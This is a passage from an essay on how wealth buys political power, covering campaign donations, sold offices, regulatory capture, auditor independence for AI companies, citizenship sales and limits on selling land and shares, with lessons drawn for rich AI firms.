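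Donors want access to officials as well as election wins. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group randomly described the attendees as either local constituents or donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. A meeting does not necessarily change an official's vote, but it is the kind of "access" that the Supreme Court says Congress may not try to equalise.

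Since 2017, Seattle has added public money to its city elections by sending eligible residents four $25 vouchers, which they can give to candidates who accept limits on donations and spending. Griffith and Noonen (2022), in *The effects of public campaign funding*, compared Seattle with similar cities and estimated that the programme raised the number of donors by 350%, total donations by 53% and the number of candidates by 86%. Incumbents also did worse. Even so, fewer than a tenth of residents typically use their vouchers.

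Vouchers did not keep large donors out. In 2019, Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's campaign for the city council, and the city had to release some candidates from their spending limits so they could respond. Most of the candidates the group backed lost. But when outside spending has no cap, candidates who accept a spending limit may have to abandon it once a rich opponent starts spending.

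Greenland restricted political donations before any such buyer arrived. In February 2025, while Donald Trump was saying that the United States should acquire the island, its parliament banned foreign and anonymous donations to parties. It also limited each party to 200,000 Danish kroner (about $28,000) in private donations, with no more than 20,000 kroner from one donor. The island has about 57,000 people, so a budget like Musk's in Texas would come to roughly $3,500 per person. The cap on each donor would also limit rich residents, whom the ban on foreign money doesn't cover. Neither rule would stop a foreign buyer from paying for its own political messages.

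When spending is limited, some money does move into less visible channels, as opponents of limits expect, but donors also hide money where spending is unlimited. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Donors have reasons to avoid attention even when they can legally give as much as they like, so removing limits would not make political money visible.

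### A cap on spending, a ban on some donors

The four questions give different answers for the three channels.

| Question | Large donations | Independent spending | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over others? | Yes, through lawmakers' gratitude and need | Yes, through election results and threats | Yes, through the content of laws |
| Harm to people who did not sell? | Yes, the resulting laws bind them | Yes, and it can drown out other speakers | Yes, if only one side can afford it |
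| Fixed supply? | Seats are fixed | Seats and voters' attention are fixed | Officials' time is fixed |
| Hard to undo? | Usually not, while elections stay fair | Usually not, while elections stay fair | Sometimes, since a law can outlast its authors |

A complete ban would go too far, because candidates need money to reach voters, and officials learn useful things from lobbyists. A cap fits campaign spending best because it leaves everyone room to speak and limits buyers however rich they become. It has to cover outside groups as well as candidates, and count all the groups one buyer funds as a single spender. Otherwise, a buyer could spend $1 billion through 1,000 committees at $1 million each. The cap also has to be high enough for a newcomer to become known, or it would protect incumbents.

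An equal cap on donations per person works better than a cap set as a share of income, as in Brazil. A ban is more suitable for donors who cannot vote, including companies, foreign states and any AI system able to hold money. Lobbying rules should require disclosure of who pays for which meetings and bar people who lobby from donating. Under these rules, a rich buyer could still own a newspaper or hire former officials.

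Public funding works best as a supplement. If 240 million Americans each received $100 in vouchers and 5% used them, candidates would share $1.2 billion, enough to run serious campaigns without rich donors. An AI-rich buyer could still outspend that sum. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave candidates extra public money when privately funded opponents or outside groups spent more. Lawmakers could adopt vouchers and fuller disclosure first, because these need only ordinary legislation, whereas a cap on independent spending would need a constitutional amendment or a different majority on the Court.

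## Public offices, regulators and citizenship

Besides using campaign money and lobbying to influence people who already hold authority, a rich buyer can try to buy authority itself, the right to make decisions that other people must obey. It might pay for a public office, pay the inspector who checks its business, hire away the staff of the agency that regulates it, or pay a government for the right to write a territory's rules. Unlike the families in the valley, who sold their own farms, the seller here is often an official selling something that belongs to the public. For example, a mayor who sells the post of building inspector keeps the money, while the residents have to live with the inspector.

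### When governments sold offices

France sold offices on a larger scale than any other European state. From 1604, an office holder who paid a yearly tax of one-sixtieth of the office's assessed value could leave it to an heir. The historian William Doyle estimates that there were about 70,000 such offices by the 1780s, including most judgeships.

The French Crown sold judgeships to raise money for wars, but it could not dismiss a judge without refunding the price, which it could rarely afford. Judges in the high courts used this security to obstruct royal tax reforms for decades. Chancellor Maupeou abolished the sale of judgeships in the Paris high court in 1771, but the next king restored it three years later. The National Assembly ended the system in August 1789 and promised compensation, much of which it paid in paper money that soon lost its value.

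Montesquieu defended the sale of public offices. He argued that in a monarchy, greedy courtiers would sell the posts anyway, and that chance would produce better officeholders than the king's choice. Selling judgeships also had the real benefit of making judges independent of the king, but it made them independent of everyone else too.

Spanish Peru provides better evidence of what buyers did with their posts. *Development for Sale* (Guardado, 2017) reports that about 83% of colonial administrators there bought their posts between 1673 and 1752. One governorship near Cuzco cost 5,000 pesos, ten times a military captain's yearly pay. Governors could earn far more than their salaries by forcing indigenous people to buy goods at inflated prices.

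Guardado (2018), in *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru*, used the prices to identify posts that people bought for this purpose. The Crown was less selective when European wars left it short of money, so she compared wartime and peacetime sales. In wartime, posts in provinces with more scope for forced sales sold for 16% more than others. They also attracted more buyers of low social status, who had less reputation to lose at court. Provinces where prices rose most in wartime had more rebellions at the time, and have lower household consumption and less schooling today.

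Guardado acknowledges that low status does not prove a governor was bad. The link to modern poverty also rests on the assumption that nothing else about these provinces changed with the wars. But the rebellions are hard to explain if the buyers governed as well as anyone else. The Crown formally stopped the sales in 1750, but it had already sold so many posts in advance that buyers were still ruling provinces in the 1770s.

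The Crown also sold seats on the councils that supervised the governors. Guardado (2022), in *Hierarchical Oversight and the Value of Public Office*, found that people who bought these seats were less likely to restrain the governors, probably because of their social and business ties, and that the sales made rebellions more likely. Selling supervisors' posts also makes the purchased posts below them worth more to their owners.

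### Why some sold posts went to good candidates

Weaver (2021), in *Jobs for Sale*, studied a health bureaucracy in a developing country where new staff paid bribes averaging 17 months' salary. By measurable quality, they were about as good as the people a merit system would have hired. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, these hires came 4.3 to 8.7 percentage points closer to the best possible set of hires than those chosen by a knowledge test would have.

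This happened because richer applicants also tended to be better ones. An auction gives the job to whoever will pay most, so it selects well when the most able applicants are also willing to pay the most. Weaver found that health services were poor for the jobs where richer applicants tended to be worse.

A buyer could do more with a post in Peru, because a colonial governor had much more power over a province than health workers have over patients. Suppose a post pays $50,000 a year for five years. An honest buyer would pay at most $250,000 for it, unless they valued the prestige. Someone who bids $1 million probably expects to make at least $750,000 by using the post's powers.

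An AI-rich buyer might bid even higher, because controlling the office could benefit its other business. If an agency is about to impose a rule that would cost the buyer $10 billion, the agency head's salary has no bearing on what the buyer would pay for the post. Choosing a competent candidate wouldn't help, because a capable agency head who works for the company can do more damage than a clumsy one.

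### What replaced sale

British infantry and cavalry officers bought their ranks, up to lieutenant colonel, until 1871. The official price of that rank in an ordinary infantry regiment was £4,500, and many buyers illegally paid more. An officer dismissed for misconduct lost the money he had paid, so the price worked as a bond for good behaviour. The economist Douglas Allen has argued that purchase made sense while governments had few ways to measure how well officials performed. But the system kept able officers without money below richer ones, and the artillery and engineers, whose officers needed technical training, never used it. After the House of Lords held up a bill to abolish purchase, the government ended it by royal warrant, and Parliament compensated officers even for the illegal part of the price.

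After Britain stopped selling army commissions in 1871, promotion went largely by seniority. Officers still needed a private income to cover their expenses, so most continued to come from wealthy families. Ending the sale of a post does not ensure that merit will decide who gets it. In Brazil, political connections strongly affect who gets public jobs, and Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) found in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* that this leads to less competent hires, so Montesquieu had reason to worry about courtiers' influence over appointments.

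Performance has improved in some cases where governments replaced patronage with rules. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, found that British colonial governors with social ties to the minister in charge got better-paid governorships, then collected less revenue and invested less. Both gaps disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments in 1930. The United States introduced entrance exams for some federal jobs in 1883, with mixed results. Aneja and Xu found that the reform reduced errors in postal delivery, while Moreira and Pérez found that it brought better-qualified staff into customs offices without making the offices more cost-effective.

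### Why legislators' votes are cheap, and why they ban bribes

A buyer can get a legislature's votes cheaply even without the pivotal bribes described earlier. In the 1790s, Georgia's legislators sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below its market value, in return for bribes of about $1,000 each. All but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, explain how rational legislators could accept so little. Voters know little about how each legislator votes, so they tend to punish a whole party or legislature. Each legislator who takes a bribe therefore exposes colleagues to punishment.

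In one example, a bill needs three of five votes. A legislator who votes yes on a bill that fails loses 5, in reputation or support. If the bill passes, each of the five loses 10, however they voted. An autocrat facing the same total loss of 50 would demand a payment of at least 50 to pass the bill, but the five legislators might pass it for almost nothing.

Suppose a bill is worth 14 to a lobbyist. Legislators who expect their colleagues to vote no will refuse any bribe below 5, and the bill fails because the three bribes needed would cost 15. But if they expect the bill to pass, each will accept a token bribe, since they will lose 10 from its passage anyway. If the bill is worth 80 to the lobbyist, who can then easily afford the 15, no legislator can count on the others to refuse, and the bill passes for almost nothing. Approaching the legislators openly, one at a time, can produce the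 same result, because the early ones know that the lobbyist can afford to bribe the later ones.

As with the developer's promises to the three neighbours, a buyer who looks rich can pay less. Suppose that casting the only yes vote would hurt a member of the US House as much as losing $1 million. A buyer who visibly values a law at more than $218 million, and has the money, may then get the 218 votes needed for very little.

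Officials who decide alone can charge more. In the 1930s, a lawyer whose client faced a claim over $10 million in bonuses lent the American judge Martin Manton $250,000, which nobody ever asked him to repay. Parties can also coordinate their members to refuse bribes or demand larger ones. One observer estimated that members of Japan's ruling party received $2.5 billion in payoffs between 1966 and 1975. Rasmusen and Ramseyer support their theory mostly with cases like these, which fit it but do not rule out other explanations, such as competition among legislators who are all willing to sell.

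The theory also explains why legislators pass laws against bribery and pay for their enforcement. Legal bribes would not make them rich, so they give up little by banning them, and the ban protects them from colleagues who would sell their votes. As in elections, penalties also raise the price of a vote. If each bribe-taker expects a penalty worth 5, the lobbyist must pay at least 15 for three votes, so a bill worth 14 to the lobbyist is no longer worth buying, though one worth 80 still is. Better-informed voters would have a similar effect, because they would hold each legislator responsible for their own vote.

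### Hiring the regulator's staff

A company that is not allowed to pay a regulator's staff can still offer them jobs later. The movement of people between regulators and the companies they regulate is called the *revolving door*. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

The prospect of a job can also make officials stricter. deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and found that those who later defended companies had mostly been tougher enforcers. A law firm wants someone with proven skill in court, and a tough record shows it. An AI company that hires a safety inspector may want technical skill too, but it also gains if other inspectors go easier on it in the hope of a similar offer.

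Many governments impose a *cooling-off period*, during which former officials may not work for the companies they regulated or, under weaker rules, may not contact their old agency. Law and Long (2011) compared the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities in American states with and without such laws. In states with the laws, fewer commissioners later took private-sector jobs, but commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The laws may have put off qualified people who expected to return to the industry, although the states that adopted them could have differed in other ways.

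A rich employer can offset a fixed waiting period by raising the salary. Suppose a company would pay a former regulator $2 million a year for ten years. If the law blocks the first two years, the company can offer $2.5 million a year for the remaining eight, for the same $20 million total. A longer ban costs the company more but makes public service less attractive, so governments that adopt one have to pay regulators better.

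A company can also weaken an agency by hiring away its staff, without influencing any of its decisions. Hiring 50 of the agency's AI specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million a year, which is little to spend on delaying a rule that would cost the company $10 billion. A cooling-off period makes it harder to take the whole team at once, but it does not stop the company from hiring the graduates the agency would have recruited next.

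### Who pays the AI auditors

Many governments rely on private auditors because they have too few inspectors of their own. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements an accord they signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

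The accord creates no legal duties and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that a company could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these rules.

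A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how audits can fail when companies choose and pay their auditors. The state required highly polluting plants to hire private firms to measure their emissions. Auditors already had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, plants could reportedly buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

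Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 plants and randomly put half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
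- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard, many of them just below the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The experiment could not show how much each of the four changes contributed.

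Italy made a similar change to local government auditing through a 2011 reform that assigned auditors to towns at random instead of letting mayors appoint them. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, especially where auditors had been most at risk of capture. The effects were larger where auditors had more expertise, which suggests that independence helps less without it.

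An auditor who earns $5 million a year from one AI company and hopes to keep the contract for five more years risks losing $25 million by writing an unfavourable report. If hiding the problem carries a 5% chance of a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty is only $5 million, so the auditor does better financially by staying quiet. Assigning auditors at random removes the $25 million threat. Instead of hiring their own auditors, AI companies could pay a compulsory levy into a fund, and a public body could draw the auditors by lot, set their fees and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

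AI audits would be harder to check than Gujarat's audits of chimney smoke, which relied on numerical limits and standard instruments. Experts still disagree about how to test whether an AI model is safe. There are also few qualified auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts own shares in the leading AI companies. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on how much an auditor earns from one client. These rules would make it safer to assign auditors at random, because random assignment does not remove the conflicts auditors already have. Gujarat's experience suggests that the rules would do much less if AI companies still chose and paid their auditors.

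### Citizenship for a fixed price

Governments can also sell citizenship. Under rules Malta adopted in 2020, a foreigner could become a citizen by paying €600,000 after three years of formal residence, or €750,000 after one. Applicants also had to buy or rent a home and give €10,000 to charity. Malta capped the scheme at 400 successful applicants a year and 1,500 in all.

In April 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Malta* that a member state may not grant nationality in return for set payments or investments. The judges reasoned that citizenship rests on a bond of solidarity and good faith, and that Malta had turned it into a commercial transaction. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended ruling for Malta because EU law leaves nationality to each country. Malta ended the scheme that July.

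The judges' reasoning resembles Sandel's objection that payment corrupts some goods. A second argument, which doesn't depend on that view of citizenship, is that the sales affect other countries. A Maltese citizen may live and work anywhere in the EU, and vote in local and European elections there, so 26 other countries had to admit the people who paid Malta for citizenship.

Buying citizenship in bulk might give a buyer political power, though a single passport gives its owner little. Malta's cap of 1,500 on citizenship sales was close to the 1,580-vote margin in its 2008 election. Its voting law offered some protection, since citizens can vote only if they have lived there for six of the previous 18 months. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, has sold citizenship since 1984. At the $250,000 minimum it set in 2023, an AI-rich buyer could spend $2.5 billion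 on citizenship for 10,000 employees, who could decide elections there if they met the residence rules.

### Buying the right to make the rules

Carvalho's worst case begins with governments exempting AI developers from ordinary rules. A government can also grant such exemptions by contract for a particular place. In 2013, Honduras amended its constitution to allow zones with their own laws, courts and taxes. An American company opened one, Próspera, on the island of Roatán in 2020. Businesses there in some regulated industries could choose to follow another country's rules or propose their own.

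Supporters of such zones argue that they give investors confidence that the rules will last, which investors rarely have in poor countries. The company bought land from willing sellers, and people who moved in agreed to its terms. Residents of the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock had not agreed to the zone, and some feared that it would expand onto their land, although the company promised not to expropriate them.

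The zones were also politically contested from the start. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier version in 2012. Two months later, Congress removed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, officially over a ruling on police reform. A court with new judges later accepted the zones.

In 2022, a new Congress voted unanimously to repeal the zones law. Próspera's owner argued that Honduras had guaranteed it legal stability for 50 years, and filed a claim for nearly $10.8 billion, about a third of the country's yearly economic output, under a trade agreement with the United States. Honduras's Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024, but an international tribunal does not have to treat that as a defence. In February 2025, the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone through Honduran courts first.

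A state must be able to make binding promises, or nobody will build a power station there. But a 50-year promise about a whole legal system binds voters who were children, or not yet born, when politicians made it. A large legal claim over such a promise can also discourage a government from changing course, even if the company would eventually lose. An AI-rich owner could afford to pursue the case for decades.

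### Which kinds of authority can be for sale

The four questions separate paid work, which a government has to allow, from the transfer of public power.

| Good | Power over others? | Harm to people who did not sell? | Fixed supply? | Hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public office | Yes | Yes, they must obey the holder | Mostly, though governments can create posts | Yes, if removal requires a refund |
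| Choice of one's own auditor | Yes, through what regulators learn | Yes, if a false report hides a danger | Qualified auditors are scarce | No, the next audit can go to someone else |
| Regulators' staff | Some, through contacts and inside knowledge | Yes, if the agency can no longer do its job | Specialists are scarce for some years | Partly, since the agency can recruit again |
| Citizenship | Little for one, more in bulk | Yes, other citizens and sometimes other countries | No | Usually |
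| A territory's right to make its rules | Yes | Yes, neighbours and later residents | Yes | Yes, as Honduras found |

Public offices and officials' decisions should be neither sold nor given away, since letting officials give posts to friends would bring back patronage. Auditors should be paid, but not by a client who can replace them. For regulators' staff, higher salaries and a cooling-off period make more sense than a lifetime ban on working for the industry they regulated, which would keep many good people out of government.

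Rich foreigners can remain eligible for citizenship on the same terms as everyone else, including several years of actual residence, with no option to pay instead of meeting them. A legislature could exempt special zones from particular rules for a few years at a time, keep the power to end the exemptions, and limit compensation to what the investor has spent. Some investors would stay away on those terms, but a later government could afford to change the law.

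## Land and company shares that may not be sold

The valley's families could sell their farms because no law stopped them. Elsewhere, governments have barred owners from selling land or shares, then lifted the ban or extended it just before it was due to end. These cases are the closest we have to a historical test of a buyout, but they are imperfect because buyers also gained land through fraud, tax debts and force, and most buyers were settlers and governments rather than one very rich company.

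### When Native Americans could sell

Until the late nineteenth century, American tribes held most reservation land in common. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the president divide it into family plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. The federal government kept legal title in trust for 25 years, during which a family could use its plot but not sell it, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. After that the family would receive full title, and the state could tax the land. Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment.

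About two-thirds of that loss, 60 million acres, was land the government declared "surplus" because it was left over once each family had a plot. Tribes ceded 38 million of these acres, and the government opened the other 22 million to settlers, according to the Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*. Native owners lost another 27 million acres under later laws that loosened the restrictions on family plots. Only the loss of family plots resembles a buyout, and many of those sales were not voluntary either.

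McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, describes what happened after a 1906 law let the secretary of the interior give full title early to anyone he judged "competent". The Indian Office approved nearly every application in 1907 and 1908. In 1908 it found that 60% of the people with full titles had already lost their land. This is the best evidence of what the freedom to sell did, since many of these owners had asked for that freedom. But some applications were fraudulent. At the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, two officials and a land dealer induced two dozen people to apply, filled in the forms, vouched for the applicants and charged them fees that left them in debt.

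Officials also forced titles on people who did not want them. Between 1906 and 1920 the Indian Office issued more than 32,000 full titles, or patents, covering 4.2 million acres, and about 10,000 went to owners who had not consented. An owner with little cash would then mortgage the land to pay the new taxes, fall behind, and either sell the land or lose it at a tax auction. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman who had to sell, said, "I took the patent but I didn't want to take it," but a land register would not distinguish her sale from a willing one.

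Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe in Idaho refused to pay the taxes on their land. In 1923 an appeals court held that the tax exemption on trust land was a property right, which the government could not remove without the owner's consent. The Indian Office then treated anyone who had mortgaged or sold their land as having consented, so most of the people it had harmed had no remedy.

An AI-rich buyer could unintentionally cause tax sales. Suppose a family pays 1% a year on a farm assessed at $500,000. If the buyer pays twice the going price for the farms around it and the assessor doubles the farm's assessed value to match, the family's bill rises from $5,000 to $10,000, though the farm earns no more than before. A tax based on what the land earns as a farm would avoid this.

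### Buying Māori land one share at a time

Māori in New Zealand lost far more land through purchase than through confiscation. From 1840 only the British Crown could buy land from Māori, a rule officials intended partly to protect them from private buyers. The legal historian Richard Boast, in *Te tango whenua*, reports that the Crown used this rule to acquire about two-thirds of the country by 1865, often at very low prices. Sellers had no rival bids to compare. Limiting who may buy can therefore leave owners worse off if the one permitted buyer wants everything they have.

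Laws of 1862 and 1865 opened the market to private buyers and created a court to turn customary rights into individual titles. At first the court could name no more than ten owners for a block of land, however many people lived on it. The named owners held legal title and could sell without the others' agreement. In Hawke's Bay, many chiefs bought goods on credit and sold land to clear the debt. Owners also had to pay for surveys, which could cost 20–25% of a block's value.

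An 1873 law listed every owner, but this let buyers purchase a block piece by piece. Government agents bought as many individual shares as they could. The court then split the block between the Crown and the remaining owners, and the agents often began buying again in the owners' part. A family that refused to sell kept its share of a shrinking block, much like the 100 families who held out in the valley.

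Between 1870 and 1928, the Crown acquired about 4 million hectares of the North Island, and private buyers acquired perhaps another 1.5 to 2 million. Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land* reports that Māori owned around 8% of the country by 1920. It puts confiscations at 1.3 million hectares, some of which the government later returned, and notes that after 1882 local councils could seize land for unpaid property taxes. Debts and court costs pressured some Māori owners into selling, but the purchases did not require military force.

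In 1909 Parliament tried to counter this method by requiring Māori owners to decide on sales together, at a meeting announced in advance. In 1913 the government, which was the largest buyer, exempted itself. The rule might have worked well against a private company, which could not have changed the law to exempt itself.

### Why Mexico's communities kept most of their land

After its revolution, Mexico gave about half its territory to farming communities, most of them called *ejidos*. Members farm their own plots and share the remaining land. Until 1992 they could not legally sell, rent or mortgage any of it. A reform that year let members convert their plots to full private ownership if their community's assembly approved.

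The rush of sales that many people expected did not come. The Mexican forestry group CCMSS (2023) reports 103 million hectares of community land in 1991 and 99.5 million in 2018. The researcher Ana de Ita puts sales since the reform at 5.3 million hectares, about 5% of the 1992 total.

The law probably helped, because an outsider could not buy plots from one family after another. Until the assembly approved conversion, members could sell plots only to other members or recognised residents, and no member could hold more than 5% of a community's land. But poor soil also made many plots unattractive to buyers, and Mexico had nothing like the forced titles of the United States. The reform also did little to improve members' access to credit, so permission to sell is not enough to attract lenders.

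Ownership figures can also fail to show who controls the land and decides what grows on it. In the farming state of Sinaloa, only 5% of the land in individual plots has become private property, but de Ita describes outsiders acquiring rights to plots by posing as residents of the community.

### What a ban on selling costs

The American law of 1934 kept the remaining trust plots in trust, and most are still there today, often beside plots whose owners can sell. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used this patchwork to measure the cost of the restriction. They compared 160-acre plots in satellite images taken between 1974 and 2012.

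In 2012, crops covered 28% of the saleable land and 11% of the trust land. Much of this gap arose because officials had granted full title more often on good land. When Dippel and colleagues compared plots within the same four square miles, where soil and terrain were alike, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to about 4.5.

Better farmers among the original owners might also have been more likely to get full title. To deal with this, Dippel and colleagues used the owners' years of birth. Children born later received plots later, so fewer of them had full title by 1934, whatever their talents. Saleable land still did better. In their 2024 version, Dippel, Frye and Leonard found that saleable plots were 13% more likely to be developed than their immediate neighbours and had 35% more land in cultivation. In 2020 the same economists roughly estimated that full title adds between $973 and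 $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a whole plot.

Credit explains part of the difference. A bank accepts land as security because it can sell the land if the borrower stops paying. It cannot do this with a trust plot, so the owner may be unable to borrow for a house or an irrigation system. Native Americans have the highest rate of mobile-home ownership in the United States, partly because a lender can repossess a mobile home but not a house on trust land.

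Inheritance explains much of the rest. When an owner dies without a will, American courts usually give the heirs equal shares in the whole plot. On ordinary land, one heir can borrow to buy out the others, or they can sell the plot and divide the money. On trust land they can do neither. If each owner has four heirs, a plot with one owner will have 64 after three generations. The average trust plot now has 13 claimants. One 40-acre tract on a Sioux reservation had 439 claimants in 1987, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. In VoxEU, Dippel and colleagues note that shared inheritance also ties up about half of Black-owned land in the rural South, so the problem can arise without a ban on sale.

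These estimates measure how people use land and give little evidence about who gains from it. A family that lost its land did not benefit if the plot later became more productive. According to the Native Lands Advocacy Project, non-Native farmers received 87% of farm revenue on the 75 reservations covered by a 2017 census, partly by leasing land from Native owners.

Land that tribes own jointly suggests a way to prevent a buyout while holding back development less. Outsiders cannot easily buy it, but the tribe is its only owner, so ownership does not pass to dozens of heirs. In 2012 people still used it less than saleable land. But between 1974 and 2012, development on it outpaced development on the trust plots by as much as development on saleable land did. Dippel and colleagues think that full title or tribal ownership would be better than leaving plots in trust, and that each tribe should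 choose between them. Frye also favours lenders that work with tribal institutions (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023).

If the valley's 1,000 farms resembled these plots, a total ban on sale could eventually cost their owners between $156 million and $762 million. A cap on holdings would cost much less, since families could still mortgage their farms and buy out their relatives. Requiring a vote before any sale to an outsider would also be better than restricting ownership of each farm to its present owner's descendants.

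### Alaska's unsaleable shares

Company shares can avoid much of this problem, because a company can keep operating and borrowing even if its shareholders may not sell. In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims in Alaska by giving about 40 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations owned by Alaska Native shareholders. As *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations* explains, shareholders may not sell or pledge their stock, and creditors cannot seize it. The corporations can still run businesses, borrow and pay dividends. In 2016, 21 of them were on a list of Alaska's 49 largest companies.

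Congress originally intended the shares to become saleable in 1991. As the date approached, Native leaders pressed for an extension, fearing that outsiders would buy the corporations and with them the land. In 1987 Congress amended the law so that each corporation's ban on sales continues until its shareholders vote to lift it. The twelve regional corporations have kept the ban.

*Title 43* of the U.S. Code makes that vote deliberately hard to win. A board can generally propose lifting the ban only once every five years, or every two if shareholders petition for it. The proposal needs a majority of all the votes in the corporation, so shareholders who don't vote count against it. A White House document in the Reagan Library objected that the bill took away a right that other companies' shareholders take for granted, and called the procedures burdensome.

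A shareholder who needs cash has good reason to agree. But a vote lets shareholders refuse a deal that each would accept alone. Suppose a share's dividends are worth $10,000 to its owner, who would also pay $8,000 to keep the corporation in Native hands. An outsider offers $15,000 a share. Like each family in the valley, an owner acting alone gains by selling, in this case $5,000. If everyone sells, each owner gains $5,000 but loses Native control of the corporation, which was worth $8,000 to them. Owners can prevent this by voting not to permit sales. An owner loses nothing by voting no, because if sales are permitted anyway, they can still sell at the same price.

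The outsider could try to buy that vote with promises like those the developer made to the three neighbours, so the law has to cover more than sales. If a corporation issues saleable stock under one of the procedures, outsiders who own it generally have no vote. Buyers must declare who really owns the shares, and anyone who uses a trust or a proxy to evade the rule counts as the owner. The settlement act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 92–203* (1971), also suspends the vote on restricted regional shares that a non-Native inherits, but restores it if the shares later pass to a Native owner.

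*ANCSA at 35* (2007) compares the extension with the end of allotment in 1934, since both kept assets in Native ownership. The extension did so without putting a federal trustee in charge. But the original settlement gave shares only to people alive in 1971, so those born later have to inherit shares or wait for their corporation to issue new ones. Any society that bans the sale of stakes has to provide them to newcomers, who cannot buy them.

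### Russia's vouchers and citizens' stakes in AI

In October 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. From the start, people could sell it for cash, exchange it for shares in state companies or put it into an investment fund. Consumer prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and many people quickly sold their vouchers for small sums. Managers and workers ended up with most of the shares in many companies, and managers often bought out the workers later.

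The vouchers explain only part of Russia's concentration of wealth. A few businessmen acquired several of the largest oil and metals companies through a separate scheme in 1995, in which banks lent the government money and took its shares in the companies as collateral. But the vouchers show that an equal distribution of tradable claims can be short-lived, especially when the recipients are short of cash and cannot tell what the claims are worth.

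Proposals to share AI wealth must also specify whether people may sell their shares. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a national fund. The fund would give every adult citizen cash and shares each year. If companies issued new shares to make these payments and citizens kept them all, citizens would own about 22% of those companies after ten years and half after 28.

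Altman would stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, but they could spend or sell what they had already received. This rule protects their income but does not keep ownership spread out, because AI-rich buyers could buy the shares back each year. A smaller American scheme, created by a 2025 law, works similarly. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that hold American shares, and the owner can withdraw it from the year they turn 18.

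A ban on selling future payments can matter a great deal to the recipient. Suppose a citizen gets $2,000 a year from an AI fund, and investors who expect no growth would pay $40,000 for the right to those payments. If the annual payment instead grows by 10% a year, it reaches about $13,500 after 20 years. An AI-rich buyer may foresee that growth better than the seller, and a seller who has spent the money cannot afford to buy the income back.

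The ban prevents people from using the future payments as security for a business loan. But it wastes less than the restriction on trust land did, because a share in an AI company earns the same profit whoever holds it, whereas a field may lie idle if its owner cannot borrow. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money, needs no such ban because it pays residents a yearly dividend without giving them shares to sell.

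Income from a fund does not give people a say in how an AI company behaves. If the fund holds voting shares, a government that cast the votes for everyone could gain great power over the industry. Citizens could instead elect the fund's trustees or vote on major questions themselves. These votes would need the protections that public elections have, and a ban on both selling and lending votes.

### Who can buy control of an AI company

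AI developers already use special shares and trusts to keep buyers from taking control. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, written before Anthropic's public filing, noted that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap hold shares with extra votes. Such shares let founders raise money from the public without giving public shareholders enough votes to overrule them.

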